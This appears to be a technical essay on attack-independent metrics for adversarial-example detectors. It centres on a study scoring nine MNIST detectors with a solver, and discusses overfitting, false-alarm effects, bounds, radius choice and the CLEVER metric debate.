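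A timeout gives no answer, so it should be reported separately. Suppose that out of 200 test inputs, the solver finds close false negatives for 120, proves that 60 have none, and runs out of time on 20. The metric is then somewhere between 60% and 70%. Counting the timeouts as proofs would make the detector look better than the evidence allows. A solution to any one of the nine copies settles an input, but eight proofs and one timeout leave it open. Joosse avoided the problem because none of his queries took longer than a minute. He had kept the radius small partly because larger radii quickly lengthened the running time.

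### The solver's answers on the two-coordinate example

In the two-coordinate example, both the classifier and the detector are linear, so the queries contain no ReLUs. With the detector's threshold at 1.1, the query for a close false negative of (0.4, 0.4) is

0.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6, 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6, x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.1.

One solution is (0.5, 0.55), whose sum is 1.05. The table lists the answers for all four test inputs at this threshold and at a lower one of 0.95.

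| Input | Sums in the allowed set | Close false negative, threshold 1.1 | Close false positive, threshold 1.1 | Close false negative, threshold 0.95 | Close false positive, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.375, 0.375) | 0.35 to 1.15 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.5 to 1.3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No | No | No | No |
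| Metric | | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

With the threshold at 1.1, the solver finds that three of the four inputs, or 75%, have a close false negative. This rate doesn't depend on the choice of attack, whereas the two attacks gave this detector false negative rates of 0% and 100%. The attack that stops at 1.02 also has an undetected rate of 75%, so no attack could do better on these inputs. No close false positive exists, because the classifier is right only for sums up to 1 and the detector flags only sums above 1.1.

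Lowering the threshold to 0.95 removes the blind strip, because a close false negative would need a sum above 1 and at most 0.95, and no sum can be both. But the detector now flags sums between 0.95 and 1, where the classifier is still right, and three of the four inputs can be altered to reach that range. For instance, (0.4, 0.4) can become (0.48, 0.5). The close false positive metric is therefore 75%, while the ordinary false positive rate is 0% because the unaltered inputs all have sums of 0.9 or less.

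The test inputs produce no close false negatives at 0.95 only because all four belong to class A. An attack can lower the sum of a class B input from 1.05 to 0.9, where the classifier wrongly outputs A and the detector does not flag the input.

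## Nine detectors scored both ways

Joosse evaluated nine detectors with both a test set built with one attack and a solver, and the two methods ranked them in nearly opposite orders. The detector with the highest test accuracy, 99.99%, had a close false negative for every image the solver checked. He concluded that the detectors had overfitted to the attack in the test set. The data also fit simpler explanations, and two of the solver's results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment.

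### One classifier, three detector types, three layers

All nine detectors protect the same classifier, the small digit network with 784 input pixels, 32 hidden units and 10 logits. Before training, Joosse added random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2, to every pixel of every MNIST image. Without the noise, a detector could have relied on MNIST's zero-valued background, as one of the ten methods from 2017 did. The classifier labelled 95.7% of the noisy test images correctly.

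He used three types of detector:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which flags an input if a weighted sum of its values is above a cut-off;
- a small neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units;
- a larger one with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

He trained a separate copy of each detector type on the pixels, the hidden layer and the logits. The linear SVM is a simplified form of the detector in *SafetyNet* (2017), which turns the values from a late layer into coarse codes and then applies a non-linear SVM. *SafetyNet* claims to detect attacks absent from the detector's training, but the linear version is too different to test that claim. The two networks resemble Metzen and colleagues' detector but lack its special training against adaptive attacks.

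The adversarial examples for both training and testing came from FGSM with ε = 0.1. After dropping the images on which the classifier or the attack failed, Joosse had 58,408 pairs of normal and altered images for training and 9,540 for testing. The solver searched within an L∞ radius of 0.002 around the same 200 random test images for every detector.

### The scores

| Detector | Input | False negatives (of 9,540) | False positives (of 9,540) | Accuracy | Close false negatives (of 200) | Close false positives (of 200) |
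|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Pixels | 1,132 | 917 | 0.8926 | 192 | 49 |
| Linear SVM | Hidden layer | 3,249 | 2,491 | 0.6992 | 116 | 95 |
| Linear SVM | Logits | 3,384 | 3,831 | 0.6219 | 175 | 38 |
| Small network | Pixels | 33 | 0 | 0.9983 | 200 | 0 |
| Small network | Hidden layer | 614 | 424 | 0.9456 | 193 | 16 |
| Small network | Logits | 1,086 | 1,257 | 0.8772 | 183 | 34 |
| Larger network | Pixels | 2 | 0 | 0.9999 | 200 | 0 |
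| Larger network | Hidden layer | 222 | 189 | 0.9785 | 196 | 7 |
| Larger network | Logits | 569 | 776 | 0.9295 | 192 | 16 |

On the test set, the larger network did best at every layer and the SVM did worst. Each type of detector did best on the pixels, less well on the hidden layer and worst on the logits. This surprised Joosse, because *SafetyNet* and Metzen and colleagues both recommend attaching detectors to deeper layers. He suggested that his classifier, with its single hidden layer, was too simple for depth to help.

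Detectors that missed fewer FGSM examples tended to have more close false negatives. The two pixel networks missed 33 and 2 of the FGSM examples, and each had a close false negative for all 200 images. The SVM on the hidden layer missed about a third of the FGSM examples but had the fewest close false negatives, 116.

Joosse summarised the relation with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. The coefficient was −0.804 between the false negatives in the test and the close false negatives, and 0.673 between the two counts of false positives.

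### The overfitting explanation

Detectors that missed fewer adversarial examples in the test tended to have more close false negatives, the opposite of what would be expected if both methods measured the same quality. Joosse's explanation is that the detectors learned to recognise adversarial examples produced by FGSM, while the solver is not limited to FGSM. Because the correlation is negative and not merely weak, he suggests that the detectors lost some ability to catch other adversarial examples as they got better at catching those from FGSM.

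He adds that larger networks have more parameters and so can overfit more easily, which would explain why they had the most close false negatives. He advises training on a variety of attacks, keeping the detector small, and using the close false negative metric to check for overfitting.

"Overfitting" usually means that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind. These detectors did well on new images, so the claim must be that they specialised in one attack. That is plausible, since the attack was the same in training and testing. But FGSM at 0.1 and a solver at 0.002 differ in both the search method and the size of the changes to the image.

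### Changes fifty times smaller

The detectors' training data contained no changes as small as 0.002. Metzen and colleagues had already found that detectors trained on large changes performed poorly on smaller ones from the same attack, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concludes from their results that different attack settings may need different detectors. The size of the changes, rather than anything specific to FGSM, could therefore explain the solver's results. Joosse lists the single radius among the limits of his work but does not discuss how far it is from the 0.1 used for FGSM.

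The noise makes small changes especially hard to detect. A normal background pixel has a value between 0 and 0.2. Moving it by 0.002 in either direction takes it out of that range only 1% of the time, and then by at most 0.002, while moving it by 0.1 takes it out half of the time. An FGSM example therefore has hundreds of background pixels with values that no normal image contains, and a network that takes the pixels as input could reach 99.99% accuracy by learning this pattern alone. If the software cut off negative values, many of these pixels would instead be exactly zero, which is just as conspicuous.

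A solver can coordinate its changes across all the pixels, so small changes may still add up. To see by how much, suppose a detector's score responds to pixel i with weight wᵢ, at least for small changes. A change of at most 0.002 per pixel can shift the score by at most

0.002 · Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 0.002 · √784 · √(Σwᵢ²) = 0.056 · √(Σwᵢ²).

Noise drawn evenly from 0 to 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.2/√12, or about 0.058, so noise on all 784 pixels gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.058 · √(Σwᵢ²). Even the best-coordinated change of 0.002 therefore moves the score by less than the standard deviation caused by noise that the detector learned to tolerate.

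A detector that flags no normal images and does not respond to changes of 0.002 labels every input in the allowed set normal. It therefore has no close false positives, and any misclassified input in the set is a close false negative. If every image has such an input nearby, the detector scores 200 close false negatives and 0 close false positives, as both pixel networks did. A detector that had learned nothing and never flagged an input would get the same scores.

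The small radius does not make these detectors any safer, because any input within 0.002 of an image is also within 0.1 of it, and an attacker who may change pixels by 0.1 can use everything the solver found. For the two pixel networks, a solver with a radius of 0.1 would also find a close false negative for all 200 images, while FGSM's examples at 0.1 escaped those networks only 0.3% and 0.02% of the time. If the solver's findings are real, the FGSM test missed a serious weakness. But FGSM with ε = 0.002 might have exposed it in seconds, because the classifier is close to linear within such a small radius, and on a linear function no other change of the same size does better than FGSM's single step.

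### False alarms predict most of the solver's results

A detector that hardly reacts to changes of 0.002 gives an image and its close neighbours the same label. A close false negative therefore occurs exactly when the detector does not flag the image and the image has a misclassified neighbour. The pixel networks' results imply that every image has such a neighbour, so the number of close false negatives should be 200 minus the number of flagged images. The close false positives should be the flagged images that the classifier gets right.

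Both numbers follow from the false positive rate on the ordinary test set, with about 191 of the 200 images classified correctly:

| Detector | Input | Close false negatives, predicted | Close false negatives, reported | Close false positives, predicted | Close false positives, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Pixels | 181 | 192 | 18 | 49 |
| Linear SVM | Hidden layer | 148 | 116 | 50 | 95 |
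| Linear SVM | Logits | 120 | 175 | 77 | 38 |
| Small network | Pixels | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Small network | Hidden layer | 191 | 193 | 9 | 16 |
| Small network | Logits | 174 | 183 | 25 | 34 |
| Larger network | Pixels | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger network | Hidden layer | 196 | 196 | 4 | 7 |
| Larger network | Logits | 184 | 192 | 16 | 16 |

For the six neural networks, every prediction is within 10 images of the reported number. The predictions use only the rate at which each detector flags normal images, and no adversarial examples. So at this radius, a neural detector gets fewer close false negatives mainly by flagging more normal images.

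This can produce the negative correlation without any overfitting. The weaker detectors had more false alarms and more misses on the test set. Their extra false alarms happened to cover some of the misclassified neighbours, which lowered their close false negatives. Their ordinary false negatives rose because they missed more FGSM examples.

Joosse left open why all nine detectors had more close false negatives than close false positives, although their test results did not consistently show more false negatives than false positives. A possible reason is that every detector leaves most normal images unflagged. If labels rarely change within the radius, unflagged images tend to give close false negatives and flagged ones close false positives.

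The SVM on the hidden layer seems to be the only detector that reacted noticeably to small adversarial changes, although it also had the most close false positives. It should have flagged about 52 of the 200 unaltered images, yet 84 had no close false negative, so for at least 30 or so images it must have accepted the original and flagged every misclassified input within 0.002. The solver seems to have found a sensitivity that the detector's test accuracy of 70% does not show.

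The SVM on the logits has a reported 38 close false positives among 200 images, which is implausibly low. Any correctly classified image that a detector flags unaltered already counts as a close false positive, and this detector flagged 40% of the normal test images, so there should be at least about 77. If the 200 images were drawn at random, the chance of a gap this large is far below one in a million. The solver's images may have differed from the test images in some way that the thesis does not mention, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

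### What nine related set-ups can show

The correlation of −0.804 does not depend on a single unusual detector. The SVM on the hidden layer has 116 close false negatives, while the others have 175 to 200, but leaving it out strengthens the correlation to about −0.93. Replacing the numbers with their ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, gives about −0.92. For the false positives, the rank correlation is about 0.91, so the two orderings agree more closely than Joosse's 0.673 suggests.

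The negative relation is therefore real in these nine results, but they give little evidence of its cause. The close false negatives have a rank correlation of −0.98 with the ordinary false positives, even stronger than their correlation with the false negatives. They also have a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of parameters, which ranges from 11 for the SVM on the logits to 26,242 for the larger network on the pixels. Bigger detectors tended to make fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so these results don't let us separate the effect of overfitting from the effects of false alarms or size.

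The nine set-ups are also not independent trials. They combine three detector types with three layers, and share one classifier, one training set and one sample of 200 images. A standard significance test would wrongly treat them as a random sample of detectors. Joosse reports one training run for each set-up, and some of the differences are tiny. For example, 192 and 193 differ by one image, and another training run might reverse their order.

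Nine related set-ups can show that a high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the other, though a single detector with scores of 99.99% and 200 out of 200 would be enough for that. The nine set-ups cannot show that improving results against FGSM generally worsens results elsewhere.

### A misclassified neighbour for every image

If the pixel networks have a close false negative for all 200 images, the classifier must misclassify an input within 0.002 of each image, whatever detector is attached. Other small MNIST networks were much harder to fool.

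Carlini and colleagues' solver found the nearest adversarial example at an average distance of 0.038, 19 times Joosse's radius. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives an average of 0.078 for 100 images on a network with 20 units per layer. Both figures are for one chosen wrong class. The nearest of all nine wrong classes would be closer, but probably not 19 or 39 times closer.

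*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) allows any wrong class, as Joosse does. Its solver, ReluVal, proved that 956 of 1,000 random MNIST images had no adversarial example within an L∞ radius of 1, and that 721 had none within 2. The radii must be in brightness levels from 0 to 255, since on a scale from 0 to 1 they would allow any image. A radius of 1 is therefore about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, twice Joosse's radius. At most 4.4% of the images had an adversarial example within that distance, compared with 100% in Joosse's experiment.

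His classifier may have been more fragile. FGSM at 0.1 fooled it on 99.7% of the images it had classified correctly, so it was not robust. But its accuracy on noisy images makes a radius of 0.002 hard to believe. The earlier calculation also applies to the classifier. If the gap between the correct logit and another logit is roughly linear in the pixels, a change of 0.002 can shift that gap by at most 0.97 times the standard deviation the noise produces in it. An image can have a misclassified neighbour within that radius only if its gap is smaller than this shift.

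If there is one rival class and the noise makes the gap follow a bell curve, an error rate of 4.3% implies an average gap of about 1.7 standard deviations, and only about 23% of images have a gap below 0.97. Spreading the errors evenly over nine rivals could raise this share to about half, but not to 100%. The calculation is rough because a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, and the noise can move an image from one piece to another. Still, a classifier this close to a mistake on every image should fail much more often when the noise differs from image to image.

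Two simple checks would help settle the matter, but the thesis reports neither. The first is to run the solver on the classifier without the detector. It should find a misclassified input near each of the 200 images, and if it does not, the results for the pixel networks are wrong. The second is to run every input that the solver found through the original classifier and detector. Joosse shows one close false negative, a 6 that the classifier labels as a 7, but does not say that he checked the rest this way. Solvers can report adversarial examples that do not exist. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* excluded two collision-avoidance networks from a comparison because rounding had caused this error in Reluplex, the forerunner of Joosse's solver. Rounding alone is unlikely to produce a false result for all 200 images, but a mistake in the query could.

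### A like-for-like repeat

Joosse's experiment fills two of the four cells in a comparison of search methods and radii:

| | Radius 0.002 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Not reported | Missed 0.02% to 35% of adversarial examples |
| Solver | Close false negatives for 58% to 100% of images | Not reported, but at least as high as at 0.002 |

A repeat would first fill in the missing FGSM cell, which needs almost no computing time. Both methods should use the same 200 images and the same denominator, so FGSM should be scored by its undetected rate. If FGSM at 0.002 gets past the pixel networks as often as the solver does, the size of the changes explains the contradiction. If FGSM rarely succeeds where the solver finds an undetected input, the search method matters.

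In tests on classifiers without detectors, solvers have found adversarial inputs in more cases than attacks have. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* gave ReluVal and the Carlini-Wagner attack the same 40 problems on collision-avoidance networks, all of which had adversarial inputs. ReluVal solved all 40, while the attack solved 6 when it started from 10 points and 24 when it started from 50. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compares an exact search with a strong gradient attack at the same radius, and the exact search found more adversarial examples. On an MNIST classifier, the exact search found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the samples at a radius of 0.1.

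The solver's cell at radius 0.1 is harder to fill, because larger radii leave more ReLUs undecided. A repeat could raise the radius in steps until the solver runs out of time. It could also measure how far each image is from its nearest misclassified input, with and without the detector. Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured this distance for classifiers, including 12 MNIST networks, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, and published their software. Their method runs several solver queries in parallel at different radii and stops any that another query's answer makes unnecessary. They argue that testing at a single radius doesn't show how much perturbation each image can tolerate.

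Testing the overfitting explanation would require new detectors. One group could train on FGSM with ε = 0.1, as before, and another on FGSM with many step sizes from 0.002 to 0.1. If the second group has far fewer close false negatives, the first group's problem was training on a single size of change. If the second group detects FGSM at every size but has just as many close false negatives, its detectors are overfitted to FGSM itself. Setting every detector's threshold to flag the same share of normal images, say 5%, would keep differences in false-alarm rates from affecting the ranking. Training each set-up several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

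No one appears to have published the experiment's code or a repeat of the experiment. Info Support, the company where Joosse did the research, presents the same data and explanation on its website. Newer work on detectors with formal guarantees uses different measures. For instance, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports the share of adversarial examples for which its detectors provide a formal certificate, not the share of normal images that have an undetected adversarial example nearby.

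## What independence from the attack means

A metric is attack-independent if it can be computed from the classifier, the detector, the test inputs and the allowed set, without specifying an attack. Both of Joosse's metrics meet this definition. An attack-independent metric can still be computed incorrectly, and it may not predict how the detector will perform in use.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) separates what counts as an adversarial example from how someone finds it. An altered input x′ must be admissible (a valid image, for instance), be close enough to x, and produce the behaviour the attacker wants. For a close false negative, that behaviour is a wrong class and no alarm. FGSM, PGD and a solver are different ways to search for such an x′. A test with an attack shows whether one search succeeded, while the close false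 negative metric depends only on whether such an x′ exists.

### Lower bounds, exact values and upper bounds

Let v be the share of test inputs that have a close false negative. Let u(A) be the undetected rate of an attack A, the share of all test inputs for which A(x) fools the classifier and passes the detector. If A always stays inside the allowed set, then

u(A) ≤ v.

If an input x counts toward u(A), then the altered input A(x) lies in B(x), the classifier misclassifies it, and the detector labels it normal. A(x) is therefore a close false negative of x, so x also counts toward v. Both rates are fractions of the same number of test inputs, so u(A) cannot be larger than v.

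The proof assumes only that A stays in the allowed set, so it covers adaptive attacks, pools of attacks and attacks not yet invented. An attack that returned the solver's input wherever one exists would reach v, so v is the highest undetected rate that any attack within the allowed set can achieve.

The inequality doesn't hold for the false negative rate, which leaves out inputs on which the attack fails. In the two-coordinate example, the step of 0.08 has a false negative rate of 100%, although v is 75%. Its undetected rate is 25%.

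The inequality also can't be used to compare Joosse's two kinds of score directly, because FGSM at 0.1 changes inputs by far more than his radius of 0.002 allows. But FGSM's undetected rate and the solver's result are both lower bounds on v at a radius of 0.1, so they can differ widely without contradicting each other.

Faulty code can loosen an attack's bound. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that public libraries often re-implement attacks without checking them against the original code, which can weaken the attacks or introduce subtle bugs.

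Incomplete proof methods, which never prove a false statement but may fail to prove a true one, give upper bounds. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) replaces the set of outputs a network can produce on the allowed set with a larger, simpler set. If no output in the larger set gives a wrong class, no allowed input does either. If some output does, it may not come from any allowed input, so the image remains undecided. Counting every undecided image as a failure gives the upper bound.

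For one MNIST classifier, this method gave a proof that test error stays below 5.8% under any attack within an L∞ radius of 0.1. Since every close false negative is a misclassified input, v would also be below 5.8% for any detector attached to that classifier.

| Method | Possible results for one input | What it gives for v |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | An undetected adversarial example, or no answer | Lower bound |
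| Incomplete proof method | A proof that none exists, or no answer | Upper bound |
| Complete search that always finishes | An example or a proof | Exact value |
| Complete search with timeouts | An example, a proof or no answer | Lower and upper bound |

With timeouts, v becomes an interval. If the solver finds a close false negative for f of n inputs and runs out of time on t, then

f/n ≤ v ≤ (f + t)/n.

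In the earlier example with 120 finds, 60 proofs and 20 timeouts, the interval is 60% to 70%. Methods that need less compute can narrow it. Suppose an attack finds undetected adversarial examples for 5 of the 20 undecided inputs, and an incomplete method proves that 9 others have none. Then 6 remain undecided, and the interval shrinks to 62.5% to 65.5%.

Timeouts can also make a metric depend on an attack. Carlini and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to set the starting point of each binary search. This affected only the running time of the runs that finished, but a better attack could have changed the distances they reported for runs that timed out.

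### Distance and radius

In the two-coordinate example, v is 0% when an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.04, 75% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.26, with the same classifier, detector and inputs throughout. Unlike the false negative rate of a single attack, v cannot fall as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does.

A tester can avoid choosing one radius by measuring the distance from each input to its nearest undetected adversarial example. In the example, the changes needed per coordinate are just over 0.125, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.25. At any radius, v is the share of inputs whose distance is at most that radius.

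The result still depends on the choice of distance. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues that the usual allowed sets represent neither natural changes nor possible attacks well. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the left hardly changes how it looks, but some pixels at its edges may go from black to white. The L∞ distance is then close to 1, so an allowed set with a radius of 0.1 excludes the shifted image. A detector could have no false negatives within this set and still miss every shifted digit that fools the classifier.

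The same work also computes the volume of an allowed set in a toy problem to show how little of the input space the set covers. For a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, a set with an L∞ radius of 0.1 covers at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. This small volume is less of a problem than the set's omission of shifts, rotations and lighting changes, because nearly all of the input space is noise that nobody would submit as a digit. The work notes that some researchers have proved guarantees for geometric changes such as rotation.

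The conditions Joosse lists keep each pixel within 0.002 of its original value but do not require it to be at least 0. A pixel at 0.001 could become −0.001, which no ordinary image contains. This probably had little effect because the noise he added makes such dark pixels rare, but it could matter on clean MNIST images, which have black backgrounds.

### The sample of inputs

The solver's answer for one image needs no statistics, but the share of images is an estimate. For the SVM on the hidden layer, 116 of 200 images had a close false negative, or 58%. The standard error is

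√(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 51% to 65%.

This formula fails when every image has a close false negative, because it gives a standard error of zero. If all 200 images have one, an exact calculation at the same confidence level gives a lower bound of about 98.2% for the true share. Both intervals assume that the 200 images are a random sample, and they apply only to images of the same kind, here MNIST digits with the same added noise.

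Two detectors tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because images on which they agree don't affect the difference. This requires knowing how many images have a close false negative for one detector but not the other, and Joosse reports only the total for each detector.

### The definition of error

The definition used so far compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the correct label of x. When the attacker has no particular wrong class in mind, Dreossi and colleagues instead compare the answer on x′ with the classifier's answer on x. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier gets x right.

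Suppose the classifier reads an image of a 7 as a 1 and the detector does not flag the image. Under the first definition, the unaltered image is already a close false negative. Under the second, it isn't, but an altered copy that the classifier correctly reads as a 7 would count as adversarial because the classifier's answer changed. About nine of Joosse's 200 images may have been misclassified before they were altered, so the choice of definition could have shifted his metric by a few percentage points.

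### The classifier's contribution

A close false negative requires a classifier error, so v depends on the classifier as well as the detector. A detector that never flags anything would have no false alarms. Its v would be below 5.8% on the MNIST classifier with a proven error below 5.8%, but could be 100% on a fragile classifier.

The corrected metric v/w measures the detector separately. Here w is the share of test inputs whose allowed set contains a misclassified input, and v/w is the share of these vulnerable inputs for which at least one misclassified input gets past the detector. Computing w requires a second set of queries without the detector. If w is zero, the test gives no evidence about how well the detector catches adversarial examples.

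In the two-coordinate example, w is 75%. With the threshold at 1.1, v is also 75%, so the corrected metric is 100%, which means the detector protects none of the vulnerable inputs.

For Joosse's detectors, the correction makes no difference if the results for the two pixel networks are right, because w is then 100% and the SVM on the hidden layer stays at 58%. Those results are doubtful, and if they are wrong, w is unknown.

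The corrected metric, v/w, can get worse while the system gets safer. Suppose 100 of 200 images are vulnerable (w = 50%) and 60 of those have a close false negative (v = 30%), so v/w is 60%. Retraining the classifier leaves 40 vulnerable images, 30 with a close false negative. v falls to 15%, but v/w rises to 75%. An operator choosing a complete system should look at v, and someone comparing detectors on different classifiers should also look at v/w.

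### Whether a close false positive is a fault

A close false positive may be an image that an attacker altered without fooling the classifier. Flagging it does little harm and may even be useful, because someone did tamper with the image. But camera noise can also set off alarms, which is a nuisance, and an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose to waste the time of the people who check them.

Some close false positives are unavoidable if the detector must catch every adversarial example. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a class A input has a sum of 0.9 and a class B input has a sum of 1.05. An attacker can turn either one into the same input, with a sum of 1.02, which the classifier labels B. The detector receives only this altered input, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. If it accepts the input, the class A input has a close false negative, and if it flags the input, the class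 B input has a close false positive.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* allows the second outcome in its definition of a robust detector. The matching measure, robust risk with detection, is the share of inputs that the system rejects or misclassifies when unaltered, or that have a close false negative. It penalises rejecting a normal input, which rules out defences that reject everything, but it does not penalise rejecting an altered one. The paper's theorem relating detection to robust classification starts from the same definition.

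The robust risk is the share of test inputs that have a close false negative, are flagged unaltered, or both, since a misclassified, unflagged input is its own close false negative. It is at least the larger of v and the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and at most their sum. For Joosse's SVM on the hidden layer, v is 58% and the detector flags about 26% of normal inputs, so the robust risk is roughly between 58% and 84%.

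The table compares four detectors on all eight inputs of the two-coordinate example, four from each class, with changes of up to 0.2 per coordinate. The coordinates of the class B inputs sum to 1.05, 1.08, 1.12 and 1.4. Lowering both coordinates of the last input by 0.2 brings its sum to exactly 1, where the classifier outputs A.

| Detector | Close false negatives | Normal inputs flagged | Close false positives | Robust risk |
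|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Flags sums above 1.1 | 87.5% | 25% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Flags sums above 0.95 | 37.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Measured by robust risk, the detector with a threshold of 1.1 is no better than no detector. A threshold of 0.95 gives the lowest robust risk but rejects every normal input of class B, so few operators would want it. Robust risk counts a rejected normal input and an undetected attack as equally bad, so an operator who considers one much worse should look at them separately.

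Real detectors can come close to flagging everything. In one CIFAR-10 test from *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, a detector set up for an L2 radius of 0.5 flagged 93.6% of normal images, so its robust risk was at least that high. With a classifier trained to resist attacks, the detector flagged only 32.2% of normal images and still caught at least 99% of the adversarial examples.

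### Worst case and frequency

Joosse's metrics measure how sparse false negatives and false positives are, as he suggests, but only loosely. For 200 images, one undetected adversarial example near each image gives v = 100%, while millions near a single image give v = 0.5%.

In the two-coordinate example with the threshold at 1.1, the blind strip covers 6.3%, 9.4%, 15.6% and 0% of the four class A inputs' allowed sets, an average of 7.8%. If the threshold were 1.001, the average would fall to about 0.1%. At both thresholds, v is 75%.

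Average-case scores such as these are defensible. If sensor noise causes the changes, an operator needs to know how often they lead to undetected errors, and one bad input among billions hardly matters. Worst-case scores can also cluster near 100%, which hides differences between detectors. Eight of Joosse's nine detectors scored 87.5% or more. A bad input may also be hard to find, depending, as Joosse notes, on the attacker's computing power and knowledge of the network.

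An attacker chooses changes deliberately, so inputs that would almost never arise at random can still be very easy to find. Suppose fooling the classifier and passing the detector requires raising the sum of 784 pixels by at least half the maximum allowed. If each pixel changes by an independent random amount within its limits, a standard inequality puts the chance of success below 10⁻⁴². FGSM can succeed in one step by increasing every pixel.

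An average also needs a rule for weighting the altered inputs, and that rule is in effect an attack. The 7.8% in the example is the expected undetected rate of an attack that picks one point at random from each allowed set. If the rule matches a particular camera's noise, the average can be a good measure for that camera. As a measure of security, the average has the same weakness as any other single-attack score.

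A tester can learn how hard the undetected inputs are to find by running attacks with increasing amounts of computing time and comparing their undetected rates with v. If PGD reaches v in a few steps, the inputs are easy to find. If no attack comes close after days of computing, the inputs may be hard to find, or the attacks may be poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that restarts and searches for the best settings give some attacks an unfair advantage when computing time is unlimited, so the tester needs to report the computing time used for each rate.

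### CLEVER and its critics

A robustness score computed without an attack can still be wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced CLEVER, which they called the first attack-independent robustness metric applicable to any neural-network classifier. It estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists. They left detectors out of its scope.

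CLEVER starts from the gap between the logits of the predicted class and another class. If the gap is 2 and can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 2/10 = 0.2 can make the other class win. This is a valid lower bound, but it requires the steepest slope anywhere near the input, which is hard to compute for a large network. CLEVER estimates it in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the gap at 1,024 random points near the input and keep the largest slope. Repeat this 500 times.
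2. Fit a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to the 500 largest slopes. The curve's upper end is the estimate of the steepest slope.
3. Divide the gap by this estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the sampled region.

If the true slope is 10 but the estimate is 4, the score is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the classifier looks safer than it is. This happened in the original experiments with Inception-v3, a large image classifier. On 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, the L2 score was higher than the size of a successful Carlini-Wagner change, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences were fairly small and that the score was too high in this way on at most 4% of images for two other large classifiers.

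Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round each pixel to one of 255 steps per unit before an ordinary classifier receives it. The classifier's answers barely change, so it is as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER scores the classifier as if it were constant and highly robust.

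CLEVER's theory assumes a function without sudden jumps, which rules out a true staircase. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. If the ramps take up one part in 10¹¹ of each step, CLEVER's 512,000 random points on a 784-pixel image have about a 99.6% chance of missing every ramp. Goodfellow added that rounding on a computer can make gradients vanish unintentionally. His main practical concern was that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell a robust classifier from a failed estimate.

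Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended CLEVER for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the staircase were not there, because the staircase's output is almost equal to its input. They tried this on a large image classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. For the second most likely class, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the preprocessing did not make the classifier look more robust. They concluded that they had addressed Goodfellow's concerns.

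The reply works for a staircase that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user could find and remove the cause of the hidden gradients. The reply does not help with a cause that nobody has noticed, and the score is still an estimate. The Inception-v3 errors occurred with no defence in place, so hidden gradients are not the only risk. A solver can also have bugs, but unlike CLEVER, which returns only a number, it returns an input that anyone can test or, in some solvers, a proof that a separate program can check.

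A more recent metric, *RDI* (2025), uses neither attacks nor gradients. It compares how tightly a classifier groups inputs of the same class with how far apart it places different classes. If the average distance is 1 within classes and 4 between them, the score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. The paper reports that RDI takes about one-thirtieth as long as a PGD test. The calculation is attack-independent, as the paper claims, but the evidence that a high score means robustness is its correlation with the success rates of attacks such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner. RDI also takes no radius as an input, so the score does not show whether an adversarial example exists within, say, 0.1 of an image.

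### Detectors built without attacks

An attack may be used to train a detector, to evaluate it, for both or for neither. Joosse trains his detectors on FGSM examples, but his metrics are attack-independent. Usually, feature squeezing and MagNet are trained without an attack but have published scores that depend on the attacks in the test.

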